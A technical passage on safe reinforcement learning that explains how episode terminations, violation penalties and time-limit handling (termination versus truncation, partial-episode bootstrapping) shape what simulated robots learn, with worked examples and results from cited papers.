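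Early in training, most failures came from the planted foot slipping. As the robot's stance improved, episodes more often ended with it riding out of bounds. The fixed set of conditions thus worked like a series of lessons, first in standing and then in riding. In all three runs, the robot learned to move the board while holding the intended stance at least about 97 percent of the time. Soenessardien and colleagues did not remove the conditions one at a time or try training without the walking policy, so it's unclear which parts of the design were necessary.

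Ending the episode when the board goes more than 1.4 metres may also have discouraged speed. The slowest of the three trained robots had the longest episodes and the highest total reward. Three runs are too few to establish the cause, but a survival bias would produce the same pattern.

### Why the rewards must not be negative

In the CaT target, $y = (1-\delta)[r + \gamma V(s')]$, a larger $\delta$ moves $y$ towards zero, so a violation lowers the target when the part in square brackets is positive and raises it when that part is negative. In the negative case, the agent learns to break its limits to escape further penalties, just as the corridor robot drove down the stairs. With a reward of −1 per step, the ranking in the earlier example reverses, because a robot without violations gets −100 and one that keeps overloading its knee gets −6.5.

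Chane-Sane and colleagues therefore assume that rewards are never negative. They note that this loses no generality because a designer can add a constant to any reward that has a lower bound. But the constant affects how cautious the agent becomes, and Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) calculate this effect exactly in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose an episode is due to end at a random step, with probability $1-\gamma$ after each one, and say the agent survives if no violation has terminated the episode by then. Adding $\kappa$ to every reward increases the expected reward at that step by $\kappa$ times the probability of survival. A larger constant makes the agent give up more of its task reward to avoid violations.

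*Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues, 2026) goes further and makes every part of the reward non-negative, because a violation shrinks penalties as well as rewards. A robot that exceeds its torque limit probably uses a lot of power, but with $\delta = 0.25$ it receives only three quarters of its power penalty. The paper therefore replaces each penalty on a quantity $\psi$ with a reward of $e^{-\psi/\mu}$, where $\mu$ sets the scale.

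The rule is safe but stricter than necessary. A violation shrinks the positive rewards by the same proportion as the penalties, so it can raise the target only if the total in the brackets is negative. Making each part non-negative guarantees that the total is never negative, and the designer doesn't have to work out how large a constant to add.

A simulated four-legged robot with an arm, trained under lunar gravity, placed the end of its arm within about 3 centimetres of the target on average and broke no hard constraints. It also spent up to ten times less time over its soft limits than a robot trained without constraints.

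### What kind of limit this enforces

The robot still broke its soft limits occasionally, as the formula implies. A violation with $\delta = 0.01$ reduces the reward the robot expects from that step on by 1 percent. If it expects 100, it loses 1, and the best policy commits the violation whenever doing so gains more than 1. If it expects only 5, it loses just 0.05, so the robot has less reason to avoid violations when it expects little further reward. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues accordingly describe soft constraints as strong preferences, not guarantees.

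The formula can also be too lenient about small overshoots in tasks with several phases. In *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Belmonte-Baeza, Redondo-Verdú and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated spacecraft to approach a tumbling object, grip it between two arms and stop its rotation. The spacecraft has to move to reach the object but should hold almost still while gripping it. A constraint on its speed has only one scale, set by the large violations during the approach. If those reach 0.5 metres per second, an overshoot of 0.01 during the grip counts as only 2 percent of the maximum, though it might be enough to lose the object.

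They solve this by splitting the constraint into a loose limit that always applies and a tight one that applies only during contact, each with its own scale. The resulting policy succeeded in 99.5 percent of 1,000 simulated trials, and training with a single constraint failed in the way they had predicted. The control program suppresses arm movements until the spacecraft is close, so the policy does not have to learn to avoid seizing the object from a distance and pulling it in.

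Milosevic and colleagues show that probabilistic termination solves a problem with a constraint on the probability of survival, whereas an ordinary constrained MDP limits the average total cost. Policies with the same probability of survival can have very different average costs. Suppose a cost of $c$ gives the agent a probability $e^{-0.1c}$ of surviving. A policy that always incurs a cost of 5 survives with a probability of about 61 percent. So does a policy that incurs no cost in 61 percent of runs and a cost of 1,000 in the others, but its average cost is about 390. Once an agent has almost no chance of surviving, further violations hardly affect its objective.

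A survival constraint makes more sense for limits on how well the agent is moving now than for a budget it can use up. Milosevic and colleagues trained a simulated human body with 90 muscles, using limits on speed, joint torque, muscle use and the force of the feet on the ground. Its gait was about as realistic as that of a specialised method, and training reached its best result after 21 million steps instead of 90 million. On eight benchmark tasks with cost budgets, their methods reduced violations substantially but didn't always meet the limit. On CarButton, where a simulated car has to press buttons, one variant either exceeded the budget or lost most of its reward, depending on how strongly violations reduced the chance of the episode continuing.

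Explicit constraints don't guarantee good results either. *SB-TRPO* (2025) proposes an algorithm for tasks where no violation is acceptable. It notes that existing methods often learn such tasks slowly or sacrifice almost everything else to reduce safety violations.

### Handing over before the violation

An agent that learns from episodes ending at violations usually has to break a limit before it can learn to avoid doing so. This is acceptable in a simulation but may not be on a real machine. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by starting with a cautious fallback policy that is assumed to be safe. Before each action, the program adds the safety cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and then following the fallback policy. If the total reaches the limit, the fallback policy takes over.

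The new policy trains in a learned model of the world, where an episode ends whenever the fallback policy would take over. The terminal reward is a pessimistic estimate of what the fallback policy would earn from there. If that reward is higher than the value of continuing, the agent is probably right to hand over. The designer doesn't have to guess a penalty, but the program still needs an explicit cost limit to determine where episodes end.

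Wendl and colleagues prove that their method keeps within the cost limit throughout training with high probability, provided that the fallback policy is safe and the model estimates its own errors well. They also tested it on a remote-controlled race car that had to drive around three tyres to reach a goal. Over five training runs on the real car, the new policy eventually earned about twice as much reward as the fallback policy, and the car never exceeded its cost limit.

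## How large must the penalty for a violation be?

A designer who knows everything about a task can calculate the smallest penalty that works. For the robot beside the stairwell, at $\gamma = 0.9$, the direct route is worth 6.58 and the detour 5.90. If the two risky moves are the second and third, a penalty of $P$ for sliding in lowers the value of the direct route by

$$(0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.95 \times 0.05 \times 0.9^2)\,P \approx 0.083\,P$$

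so the detour becomes the better route once $P$ exceeds about 8.1. Designers seldom know the probabilities that go into such a sum, and the theorem for ET-MDPs asks only for a terminal reward that is low enough. Three groups of researchers have tried to say how low that is, using more general facts about the task.

### States with no way back

The required size of the penalty depends partly on how late it arrives. When a speeding car is too close to a pedestrian to stop, it has not hit anyone yet, but the collision is already certain. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) calls such a state irrecoverable. Every possible sequence of actions from an irrecoverable state leads to a violation, though the state is not itself a violation. A state is safe if it is neither a violation nor irrecoverable.

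*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) uses the control theory term "viability kernel" for the set of states from which an agent can avoid failure forever. In an environment without randomness, these are the same as the safe states. An agent that leaves the kernel may collect reward for a while before it fails. The penalty comes only at the failure, so discounting shrinks it, but it still has to outweigh the reward collected on the way.

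### A bound from the range of rewards

Thomas and colleagues assume that the world is deterministic, that every reward lies between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, and that an unsafe action leads to a violation within $H$ steps whatever the agent does next. After the violation, the agent enters an absorbing state and receives a reward of $-C$ on every step.

The best an unsafe action can do is to earn $r_{\max}$ for $H$ steps and $-C$ from then on, which is worth

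$$\frac{r_{\max}(1-\gamma^{H}) - C\gamma^{H}}{1-\gamma}$$

A safe action leaves the agent able to stay safe forever. The worst it can earn by doing so is $r_{\min}$ on every step, or $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$ in total. Every safe action therefore beats every unsafe one if the first amount is smaller than the second, which rearranges to

$$C > \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $H = 10$, $\gamma^H$ is 0.904, so $C$ must exceed 0.106 for rewards between 0 and 1, and 1.106 for rewards between −1 and 0. The thresholds differ by exactly 1 because the second range is the first with 1 subtracted from the reward at every step, so the absorbing state's reward must also be 1 lower.

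These penalties apply at every step, forever. Most programs instead give a single penalty and then zero reward. The equivalent single penalty is $C/(1-\gamma)$, or 10.6 for the first range and 110.6 for the second. A designer who switches from rewards for progress to penalties for delay may need a crash penalty ten times as large, even though the differences between the rewards haven't changed. With penalties for delay, an agent that stays safe could lose 1 on every step, a discounted total of 100, and crashing has to be worse than that.

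The derivation contains a small error. In the assumption, the $H$ steps start at the irrecoverable state, but in the proof they start at the action that leads there, one step earlier. Correcting this changes 0.106 to 0.117 and 1.106 to 1.117. The change matters little in practice because the bound is already cautious. It compares the best possible unsafe run with the worst possible safe one, and few tasks contain both.

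### Imagining violations before they happen

To use the bound during training, an agent has to identify unsafe actions, preferably without trying them. Thomas and colleagues do this with a learned model of the world. In their theory, the model predicts a set of possible next states for each action, and this set always contains the true next state. The agent rates each action by the worst state in its set. If some action has a value of at least $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$, the agent's top-rated action is certain to be safe, since no unsafe action can score that high. Far from the agent's experience, the sets may be so wide that no action reaches this value.

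Their program, SMBPO, trains several neural networks to predict what happens next, then simulates ten-step runs from situations the agent has actually encountered. The proof doesn't cover SMBPO because the program averages over the networks' predictions instead of taking the worst. Taking the worst worked less well, probably because it made the agent too cautious to explore. The penalty does follow the formula, and the program recalculates $C$ from the highest and lowest rewards observed so far.

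The tests used four simulated robots: Hopper, Ant, Humanoid and a version of HalfCheetah whose episodes end if its head touches the ground. Each robot earned reward for moving forwards but no bonus for surviving, and a violation ended the episode. SMBPO earned at least as much reward as four model-free safety methods, with a fraction of their violations. That comparison partly measures the benefit of having a model. MBPO, the program on which SMBPO is based, is a fairer comparison and corresponds to setting $C$ to zero. It learned about as quickly as SMBPO but committed more violations.

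The experiment also included MBPO with the survival bonus restored, which amounts to choosing a fixed $C$. A bonus of $b$ on every step until a violation, and zero afterwards, ranks policies the same way as no bonus before a violation and $-b$ on every step after it, because the two schemes differ by $b$ on every step forever. On Humanoid, where the usual bonus is 5, restoring it is like setting $C$ to 5. The experiment thus compares a constant picked by the task's designers with one calculated from a formula. Thomas and colleagues plot the results for both but do not discuss the bonus separately. Their results are better evidence that a penalty helps than that calculating its size helps.

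The same reasoning can be used to limit value estimates instead of setting a penalty. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025), a method for learning from recorded data, uses it to derive a threshold that the estimates for unsafe actions should stay below.

### How the threshold grows when failure is slow

Massiani and colleagues study a one-off penalty $p$. They prove that a finite threshold $p^*$ exists if there is a longest time $T_f$ for which an agent outside the viability kernel can put off failure. They too assume a deterministic world. In continuous time the threshold is

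$$p^* = [R\,\tau - V_{\min}]\,e^{T_f/\tau} - R\,\tau$$

Here $R$ is the highest rate of reward outside the kernel, $V_{\min}$ is the lowest value an optimal agent can have inside it, and $\tau$ is the agent's time horizon. The discount factor is $\gamma = e^{-1/\tau}$, so a discount factor of 0.99 corresponds to a horizon of about 100 steps. With the worst-case rewards used above, their formula for discrete steps gives penalties of 12.7 and 111.7, close to the earlier 10.6 and 110.6.

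Any penalty above the threshold leaves the best safe policy unchanged. An optimal agent that starts inside the kernel never fails, so it never receives the penalty, and its value doesn't depend on the penalty's size.

The exponential can make the threshold enormous. In one example, a robot on a shelf loses 1 per unit of time until it reaches the far end, where it loses nothing. If it drives off the ledge, it gains 1 per unit of time until it hits the ground and breaks. Driving from the ledge to the far end takes 5 units of time. For different horizons and falling times, the formula gives these thresholds:

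| Horizon $\tau$ | Time to hit the ground $T_f$ | Threshold $p^*$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 59 |
| 1 | 1 | 4.4 |
| 100 | 1 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 5 | 295 |
| 1 | 10 | 43,900 |

A very short-sighted robot needs a large penalty because it barely counts the landing. A longer horizon lowers the threshold at first, but then raises it slightly because a far-sighted robot also counts more of what it loses by driving to the far end. With no discounting, the threshold is 6, which is the 5 that the robot loses by driving to safety plus the 1 that it gains by falling.

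Massiani and colleagues conclude that penalising an early sign of failure is better than penalising the failure itself. If the episode ended as soon as the robot crossed the ledge, $T_f$ would be zero and a penalty of about 1 would be enough, however long the fall. Ending episodes early can therefore reduce the penalty needed, provided the designer can recognise the point of no return.

*Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (2024) describes a related problem with using a single large penalty. Discounting shrinks the penalty, which makes the values of safe and irrecoverable states hard to tell apart. The paper instead proposes rewards that give every safe state a positive value and every irrecoverable state a negative one.

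### Rewards that call for a larger penalty

The threshold also depends on the task rewards. Massiani and colleagues calculated it for a simplified satellite that fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. When the only reward was 1 for resting at the target orbit, any penalty above zero was enough, because the satellite could reach the reward from every safe state but not from any doomed state.

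They then tried a reward of 1 whenever the satellite was near the right height, regardless of its speed. A satellite passing through at high speed gets this reward even if it can no longer stop before failing. The threshold rose to 111. A different reward function, which penalised high speed and thruster use, raised the threshold to 136, because the satellite sometimes has to move fast or fire its thruster to avoid failing. The discount factor was 0.6, so the agents were very short-sighted.

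Both rewards are the kind of hint that designers add to speed up learning. If a robot keeps failing, its designer might therefore check whether it can earn rewards on the way to a failure, or incurs penalties while avoiding one, before increasing the failure penalty.

### When outcomes are random

No penalty can reliably enforce a limit on average risk. Under a 5 percent limit on slides, the stairwell robot should take the direct route in about half its runs. But with a penalty below 8.1 the optimal policy always goes direct, and with a penalty above 8.1 it always takes the detour. At the threshold the two routes are equally good, so any mix of them is optimal, including always going direct. Massiani and colleagues show that this problem arises in constrained MDPs more generally. They also expect penalties to harm performance where bad luck can cause a failure from every state.

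Thomas and colleagues sketch a version of their bound for random outcomes. They call an action risky if the chance of an eventual violation is at least $p$, even when the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards, and assume that a risky action causes a violation within $H$ steps with probability at least $q$. One of their conditions has $q\gamma^H - p$ as its denominator, so no penalty can satisfy it unless $q\gamma^H$ is larger than $p$. With rewards between 0 and 1, $p = 0.05$, $q = 0.5$, $H = 10$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the penalty $C$ must be above 1.36, about 13 times the figure for a deterministic world.

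The condition fails if the task has actions at every level of risk, so the bound is usable only when there is a clear gap between the safe actions and the risky ones. An action with a 5.1 percent risk counts as risky and one with 4.9 percent doesn't, but a penalty lowers their values by almost the same amount. The paper notes that $q$ can't exceed $p$, because the denominator would then be negative, which would rule out every penalty.

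### The Minmax penalty

*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2024) requires only that an optimal policy make the chance of reaching an unsafe state as low as the environment permits, even if that isn't zero. The Minmax penalty is the smallest penalty that achieves this for any task rewards within a known range.

They introduce it with a small chain of states. In a four-state version without randomness, the agent can step straight into an unsafe state, which ends the episode, or take two steps to the goal through a middle state. Each ordinary step gives a reward of −1, without discounting, so the route to the goal totals −2. If entering the unsafe state also gives −1, that is the optimal choice. If it gives −2, the two routes tie, and below −2 the route to the goal is better.

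Their estimate for larger problems uses two properties of the environment. The diameter, $D$, is the largest expected number of steps to the end of an episode, over all starting states and all policies that eventually finish. The controllability, written $K$ here, is the smallest difference that a change of policy can make to the chance of finishing safely, leaving out changes that make no difference. The formula is

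$$\bar R = (R_{\min} - R_{\max})\,\frac{D}{K}$$

For the chain, rewards lie between −1 and 0, $D$ is 2 and $K$ is 1, which gives −2.

The agent could gain at most the reward range times $D$ in task reward by taking a more dangerous route. The formula divides by $K$ because a penalty counts only in proportion to the change in risk. If the safer route reduces the chance of a violation by one percentage point, a penalty of 100 improves its relative value by only 1. The penalty may therefore need to be very large when the agent has little control over its risk.

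According to the original theorem, any penalty harsher than the value this formula gives would make the optimal policy safe for every reward function, and any milder one would make it unsafe for every reward function. The second claim is false. In a one-step counterexample, one action reaches the goal, the other reaches the unsafe state, and task rewards lie between 0 and 1. Both $D$ and $K$ are 1, so the formula gives −1. A penalty of −0.5 is milder, but the reward for reaching the goal is at least 0, so going to the goal is optimal for every permitted reward function.

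The first claim also needs a condition, because it can fail if the range of rewards doesn't include zero. Suppose rewards lie between 1 and 2, the goal is one step away and the unsafe state is ten steps away. The formula gives a penalty of −10. An agent could earn 18 on the way to the unsafe state and finish with about 8, while going straight to the goal might earn 1. Survival bias could therefore lead the agent to take the longer route even though it ends in a violation.

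The 2024 version replaces the single formula with a lower and an upper bound on the Minmax penalty. It also states that estimating the penalty accurately is NP-hard, which means that no efficient general method is known. *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) presents a practical rule in which the agent tracks the lowest and highest values it has estimated for any state and uses the difference as its penalty.

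The team had tested a learned estimate of this kind in a grid with lava, where the agent sometimes slipped. When it slipped more often, the learned penalty grew and the agent took longer, safer routes. Failures still became more common, because the agent started next to the lava.

The experiments also used Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks, and ended the episode whenever the robot touched a hazard. Agents trained with an ordinary learning algorithm, its Lagrangian version or CPO all earned high rewards but kept hitting hazards, even though the two constrained methods had a cost limit of zero. The learned penalty greatly reduced the failure rate but also lowered reward somewhat. When touching a hazard did not end the episode, a case the theory does not cover, the penalty still reduced violations, but the agent struggled to earn reward.

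### Why training suffers from penalties that theory allows

The theorems about large penalties compare optimal policies. A learner has to choose on the basis of what it can do now. Suppose a robot earns 1 for each step it walks and 0 for each step it stands still, and that standing is perfectly safe. A fall ends the episode and gives $-P$. If an untrained robot falls on 2 percent of its walking steps, the expected reward for a step is

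$$0.98 - 0.02\,P$$

which is negative when $P$ is above 49. With a penalty of 100, the robot does better by standing still, and then it never gets the practice it needs to walk safely. Once it falls on only one step in 10,000, walking would be worthwhile even with a penalty of 9,000. The penalty of 100 is thus harmless to a skilled walker but can prevent the robot from becoming one.

A penalty doesn't have to be extreme to slow learning. When Thomas and colleagues set the penalty $C$ by hand, larger values led to substantially fewer violations, but the robots took longer to learn to earn reward. This tradeoff may be worthwhile on a physical machine, where each violation can cause damage.

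Large penalties also make values harder for a neural network to learn. Training usually adjusts the network in proportion to its errors. If one step in a batch of 256 is an unexpected violation with an error of 1,000, and the other errors are about 1, the violation can affect the update about four times as much as the rest of the batch combined. The network may then lower its estimates for safe states that resemble the dangerous one, because it uses the same parameters for all of them.

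In the theory, the values of safe states do not depend on the values of states outside the viability kernel. Massiani and colleagues acknowledge that this does not hold for neural networks, and they leave open whether a finite penalty still guarantees safety. They recommend the smallest penalty that is large enough.

A penalty that is safe for one task can be far too large for another. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports tests of fixed cost weights from 0.3 to 1,000 on five simulated tasks. The agent still earned at least 75 percent of the reward it earned with no penalty up to a weight of 1 on a small navigation task, 10 on two of the others and 30 on the remaining two.

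### Fixed penalties and adjustable multipliers

A Lagrangian method typically adjusts its multiplier $\lambda$, the weight on the cost, by the rule

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\text{average cost} - d)\}$$

where $d$ is the cost limit and $\eta$ a step size. If a violation has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, $\lambda$ is simply the penalty for a violation. It rises while violations are too frequent and falls when they are rarer than the limit permits. With a limit of zero, it can never fall.

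Adjusting the penalty multiplier during training spares the designer from guessing its value, and the penalty can start small while the agent still makes many mistakes. *EigenSafe* (2025) reports that a single multiplier grew large enough during training to enforce its safety constraints. But the agent has to commit violations before the multiplier rises, and the adjustment can be unstable. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains the instability. For a fixed policy, the best multiplier is zero if the average cost is below the limit and as large as possible if it is above. A tiny change in cost can therefore switch the best multiplier from one extreme to the other. The paper proposes making the multiplier respond more smoothly.

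Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two approaches on two simulated tasks. A wheeled vehicle had to follow a winding path that swung out of its lane, and a four-rotor drone had to fly a loop whose top was above a height limit. In both tasks, the agent had to leave the path to stay safe. They trained SAC, a standard learning algorithm, with a penalty of either 1 or 1,000. The constrained methods were CPO and SAC with a multiplier. PS2, the paper's own method, corrects each action so that a backup policy can still bring the machine to safety. The table shows the share of test episodes without a violation and the typical distance from the path, with ten training runs per method.

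| Method | Vehicle: safe | Distance (m) | Quadrotor: safe | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 1 | 1.8% | 0.53 | 47.3% | 1.00 |
| Penalty of 1,000 | 100% | 1.11 | 99.9% | 1.14 |
| Multiplier | 30.0% | 0.52 | 58.6% | 1.94 |
| CPO | 64.2% | 2.51 | 70.0% | 10.62 |
| PS2 | 100% | 0.53 | 100% | 0.59 |

The agent trained with the large penalty was much safer than those trained with either constrained method. On the quadrotor, it also stayed closer to the path, although it had some help because Yun and colleagues did not start its training from scratch.

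The results also show that an oversized penalty can lead to worse performance. On the vehicle task, PS2 was as safe as the agent with the large penalty, but it stayed half as far from the path and matched the desired speed and heading better. A better safe policy therefore existed, and although a penalty of 1,000 should not in theory have made it less attractive, training with that penalty failed to find it. PS2 needs a model of how the machine moves, which many designers don't have.

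Results from two tasks are limited evidence for choosing between penalties and multipliers, especially as the table counts an episode as unsafe after a single violation. That standard favors a large penalty over a method designed to control average cost. For tasks that allow some cost, Jiang, Mai and colleagues let the agent observe its accumulated cost, as in an ET-MDP, and penalize only runs that break the constraint.

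## What goes wrong when a time limit is treated as a failure?

Most designers give training episodes a time limit, and an agent that learns to avoid accidents will reach that limit more and more often. In the earlier example, a designer stops every run in the room after 50 moves to keep training varied. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the square two moves from the door is worth 9. When the robot moves from there to the square beside the door, the target is usually $0.9 \times 10 = 9$. If that move is the fiftieth and the program codes the timeout as a termination, the target is 0. The robot sees the same squares in both cases, so the learner averages the two targets. If one visit in ten runs out of time, the estimate settles near 8.1, and the error spreads to the estimates for squares further back.

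The error can be much larger in a task with no natural end. Suppose a robot earns 1 for every step it walks, never falls, and sees no difference between one step and the next. At $\gamma = 0.99$, walking is worth 100. If the program treats a limit of $T$ steps as a termination, one step in $T$ has a target of 1 and all the others have a target of $1 + 0.99V$. The estimate settles at

$$V = \frac{1}{1 - 0.99\,(1 - 1/T)}$$

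which is about 91 for a limit of 1,000 steps, 75 for 300 and 50 for 100. The learner values walking as though every step carried a 1 in $T$ risk of a fatal accident.

### Two ways to handle a time limit

The right correction depends on why the limit exists. If it is a real deadline, like the door that locks after 50 moves, the agent has to observe the time left, which Pardo and colleagues call time-awareness. With $n$ steps left before the move, the target is

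$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{at every ending, including the time limit} \\ r + \gamma V(s', n-1) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The conflict disappears because the learner keeps separate values for a square with one move left and the same square with ten.

If the limit exists only to make training more varied, the agent doesn't need to see the clock, but the learner has to keep bootstrapping when time runs out. Pardo and colleagues call this partial-episode bootstrapping:

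$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{at endings that belong to the task} \\ r + \gamma V(s') & \text{otherwise, including the time limit} \end{cases}$$

This also removes the conflict, because a timeout no longer changes the target. The faulty program sets future value to zero at a timeout, which is correct for a real deadline, but it doesn't show the agent how much time remains, so the agent can't predict when the zero will apply.

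### A jump that pays only at the end

Pardo and colleagues illustrate time-awareness with a two-state task. The agent starts in state A, where it can stay for a reward of 0 or jump to state B for a reward of 1. B is a trap that gives −1 on every step after the jump. In a five-step episode, an agent that jumps immediately collects $1 - 4 = -3$. An agent that waits until the fifth step to jump collects 1, because the episode ends before the trap gives any negative reward.

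An agent that can see the clock learns to wait and then jump. An agent that can't see it has to treat the first step and the fifth alike, and its best policy is never to jump, for a return of 0. Two-step episodes are an exception, since jumping with probability one half averages 0.25. If the limit is only a training convenience, jumping is always a mistake. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the trap is worth −100, so the jump is worth $1 - 99 = -98$. The recorded episodes are identical whether the limit is part of the task or only a training convenience, so the learner can't tell from them which behavior the designer wants.

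An agent that can see the remaining time may also take more risks as the deadline approaches. In the driving task described earlier, staying in the queue advances the car with probability 0.5, while overtaking advances it with probability 0.8 and causes a collision with probability 0.1. Suppose the car is one place from the exit. With one move left, overtaking is better. With two moves left, it is better to wait first and overtake only if necessary, which succeeds with probability $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.9$. Trying to overtake first, and again if necessary, succeeds with probability $0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.88$, assuming a failed attempt without a collision leaves the car where it was. The time-aware agents learned to adapt to the remaining time in this way. This is correct under a real deadline, but if the designer added the deadline only for convenience, the car learns to take unnecessary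 risks.

### Two goals and three moves

A small gridworld shows how the faulty program can be wrong under both readings of the limit. The agent starts in a random square and gets a reward of 50 for reaching one corner or 20 for reaching the opposite corner. Each move gives a reward of −1, and staying put gives 0. The episode ends when the agent reaches either of these corners or after three steps, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99.

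A square next to the larger goal is worth 49. From any square that isn't next to a goal, the faulty learner bootstraps on two thirds of its visits and sees a timeout on the other third. Its estimate therefore settles at

$$V(s) = -1 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.99 \times \max V(s')$$

where the maximum is over the neighbouring squares. The table applies this formula to squares at different distances from the larger goal, ignoring the smaller one, and compares the results with the correct values.

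| Moves to the larger goal | Faulty estimate | Correct, with three moves left | Correct, with no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.0 | 49.0 | 49.0 |
| 2 | 31.3 | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| 3 | 19.7 | 46.0 | 46.0 |
| 4 | 12.0 | 0 | 44.6 |
| 5 | 6.9 | 0 | 43.1 |

From four moves away, the robot can't reach the goal in three steps, so under a real deadline it should stay put. Because of the faulty estimate of 12, it heads towards the goal anyway and loses 1 on each move. Without a deadline, the same estimate is far too low. The faulty agent always headed for the nearest goal, while the time-aware agent did so only when it had enough time and otherwise stayed put.

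With partial-episode bootstrapping, the agent learned to go for the larger goal from everywhere, which the rewards favour in the long run. Even next to the smaller goal, where stepping in is worth 19, walking to the larger one is better if it is at most 23 moves away. No training episode lasted more than three moves, so the agent had to piece this policy together from many short episodes.

Learners that add up the rewards of whole episodes instead of bootstrapping don't overrate goals that are out of reach. But in the two-state task, they still can't learn when to jump unless they can observe the clock.

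### Hopping for 300 steps or for a million

Pardo and colleagues then tested both corrections on simulated robots, using PPO. In episodes of 300 steps, a one-legged hopper that was given the remaining time as an input learned to throw itself forwards just before time ran out, which they call a photo finish. The dive adds distance, and the fall that follows brings no penalty because the episode is over.

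Without the clock, the hopper did not learn to dive. When the experimenters also removed discounting, training became very unstable, and the hopper learned to stay in place and collect its survival bonus. Discounting had limited the damage, because without it the conflicting targets for one posture can differ by the whole sum of rewards still to come.

On some tasks, ordinary PPO did as well as the time-aware version at first and then stopped improving. Pardo and colleagues attribute this to the agents' own progress, since a better walker falls less and reaches the time limit more often. A developer who sees the learning curve flatten may suspect the network or the rewards, when the cause is that the agent has become good enough to reach the time limit.

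A hopper that dives at step 300 fails if the goal is to keep hopping. With partial-episode bootstrapping, an agent trained only on 200-step episodes hopped for at least a million steps, the limit of the tests and about two hours of simulated time. In the main comparison, with training episodes of 300 steps, partial-episode bootstrapping also clearly beat ordinary PPO, even though the experimenters also tried ordinary PPO with 1,000-step episodes.

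A hopper can fall within its first few steps, so short episodes may be enough for it to learn to avoid falling. In another task, a ball had to push a cube to a target, after which a new target appeared. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough for one target, while test episodes lasted 1,000. Ordinary PPO reached far fewer targets than the agent that bootstrapped at timeouts. If rewards are treated as ending after a delivery, the final position of the ball and cube doesn't affect the agent's expected return, even though it matters for reaching the next target.

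Bootstrapping is only as accurate as the agent's value estimate for the state where the episode was cut off. If every episode starts in the same place and stops early, the agent may never see the later part of a long task, and it will bootstrap from a guess. Pardo and colleagues recommend starting episodes from a wide range of states, so that short runs together cover the whole task.

### How much the correction is worth

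Rudin and colleagues measured this effect while training thousands of simulated legged robots at once. Each robot started again after a fall or after 20 seconds (1,000 steps). The learner can predict a fall from the robot's posture and speed, but it can't predict a timeout because its observations don't include the time. Adding the estimated future reward at each timeout raised total reward by about 10 to 20 percent on both flat and rough ground, and it made the value estimates much more accurate. If no robot falls, only one step in a thousand is a timeout, so mishandling a tiny share of the data was enough to lower the total reward. Robots could still learn to walk without the correction.

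Rudin and colleagues also suggest why other programmers could ignore the problem. Many programs assume that an episode never times out, or times out only on the last step of a batch of data. With thousands of robots, each one contributes only 24 steps to a batch, so a 20-second episode spans about 40 batches and can time out in the middle of one.

Reda and colleagues found the same benefit with TD3. The improvement was clearest for two simulated robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, which reach the time limit more readily than the others.

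Mishandled timeouts also make old data misleading. Many learners use experience replay, which means they store past steps and train on them repeatedly. But how often a state leads to a timeout depends on the policy. For example, an agent times out at the start only if it waits there. Once the policy changes, the stored timeouts reflect behavior the agent no longer follows. Earlier researchers had reported that a large store of past steps could badly slow learning in a gridworld with a limit of 200 steps. When Pardo and colleagues repeated the experiment with bootstrapping at timeouts, learning was much faster and the size of the store hardly mattered.

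### Bootstrapping through a real failure

A programmer who fixes timeouts by bootstrapping at every ending makes the opposite mistake of treating failures as timeouts. Suppose a walking robot earns a reward of 1 per step, and the program stops it when it leans more than 60 degrees. If the program treats the stop as a termination, the target for the step that crosses the limit is 1. If it bootstraps, the target also includes the estimated value of leaning at 61 degrees. As with the virtual fence around the stairwell, no experience corrects this estimate. A neural network will probably put it close to the value at 59 degrees, from which the robot has often recovered. If that value is 80, the target is about 80 instead of 1. Crossing the limit then barely reduces the return the robot learns to expect, so the stop no longer teaches it to stay upright.

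Automatic resets can cause another version of this error. If the observation after a slide into the stairwell already shows the starting square, a learner that bootstraps from it will treat the slide as a move back to the start. If the robot could take the detour from there, that move is worth $0.9 \times 5.90$, or about 5.3. The penalty needed to make the detour optimal rises by the same amount, from 8.1 to 13.4. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium v1.0* describes a change that makes this mistake harder to make. The last step of an episode now returns that episode's final observation, and the new episode begins on the following call.

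If the rewards are negative, bootstrapping through a failure can keep the agent from learning to end episodes by failing. In the corridor, the learner would count further step penalties after a crash, so the robot would lose its reason to drive down the stairs. In both cases, the stop affects the learned values only through any reward or penalty attached to it.

Whether bootstrapping is an error depends on whether the stop is part of the task. Pardo and colleagues recommend bootstrapping after any ending that the environment itself does not cause. Official descriptions of Gymnasium differ on what counts as truncation. Towers and colleagues define it only in terms of time, which excludes the Farama Foundation's example of a robot going out of bounds. A designer who follows the Foundation's guide and wants the robot to respect a boundary has to add a separate penalty for crossing it. Designers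 face the same choice between termination and truncation when a person presses a robot's stop button.

### How Gymnasium came to report two signals

For years, the most popular interface for training environments made the error easy. Gym, the OpenAI library that preceded Gymnasium, returned a single signal called "done" whenever an episode ended. It recorded whether a time limit was responsible in a separate collection of extra information, which many programmers never looked at. They wrote the target as

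$$y = r + \gamma\,(1 - \text{done})\,V(s')$$

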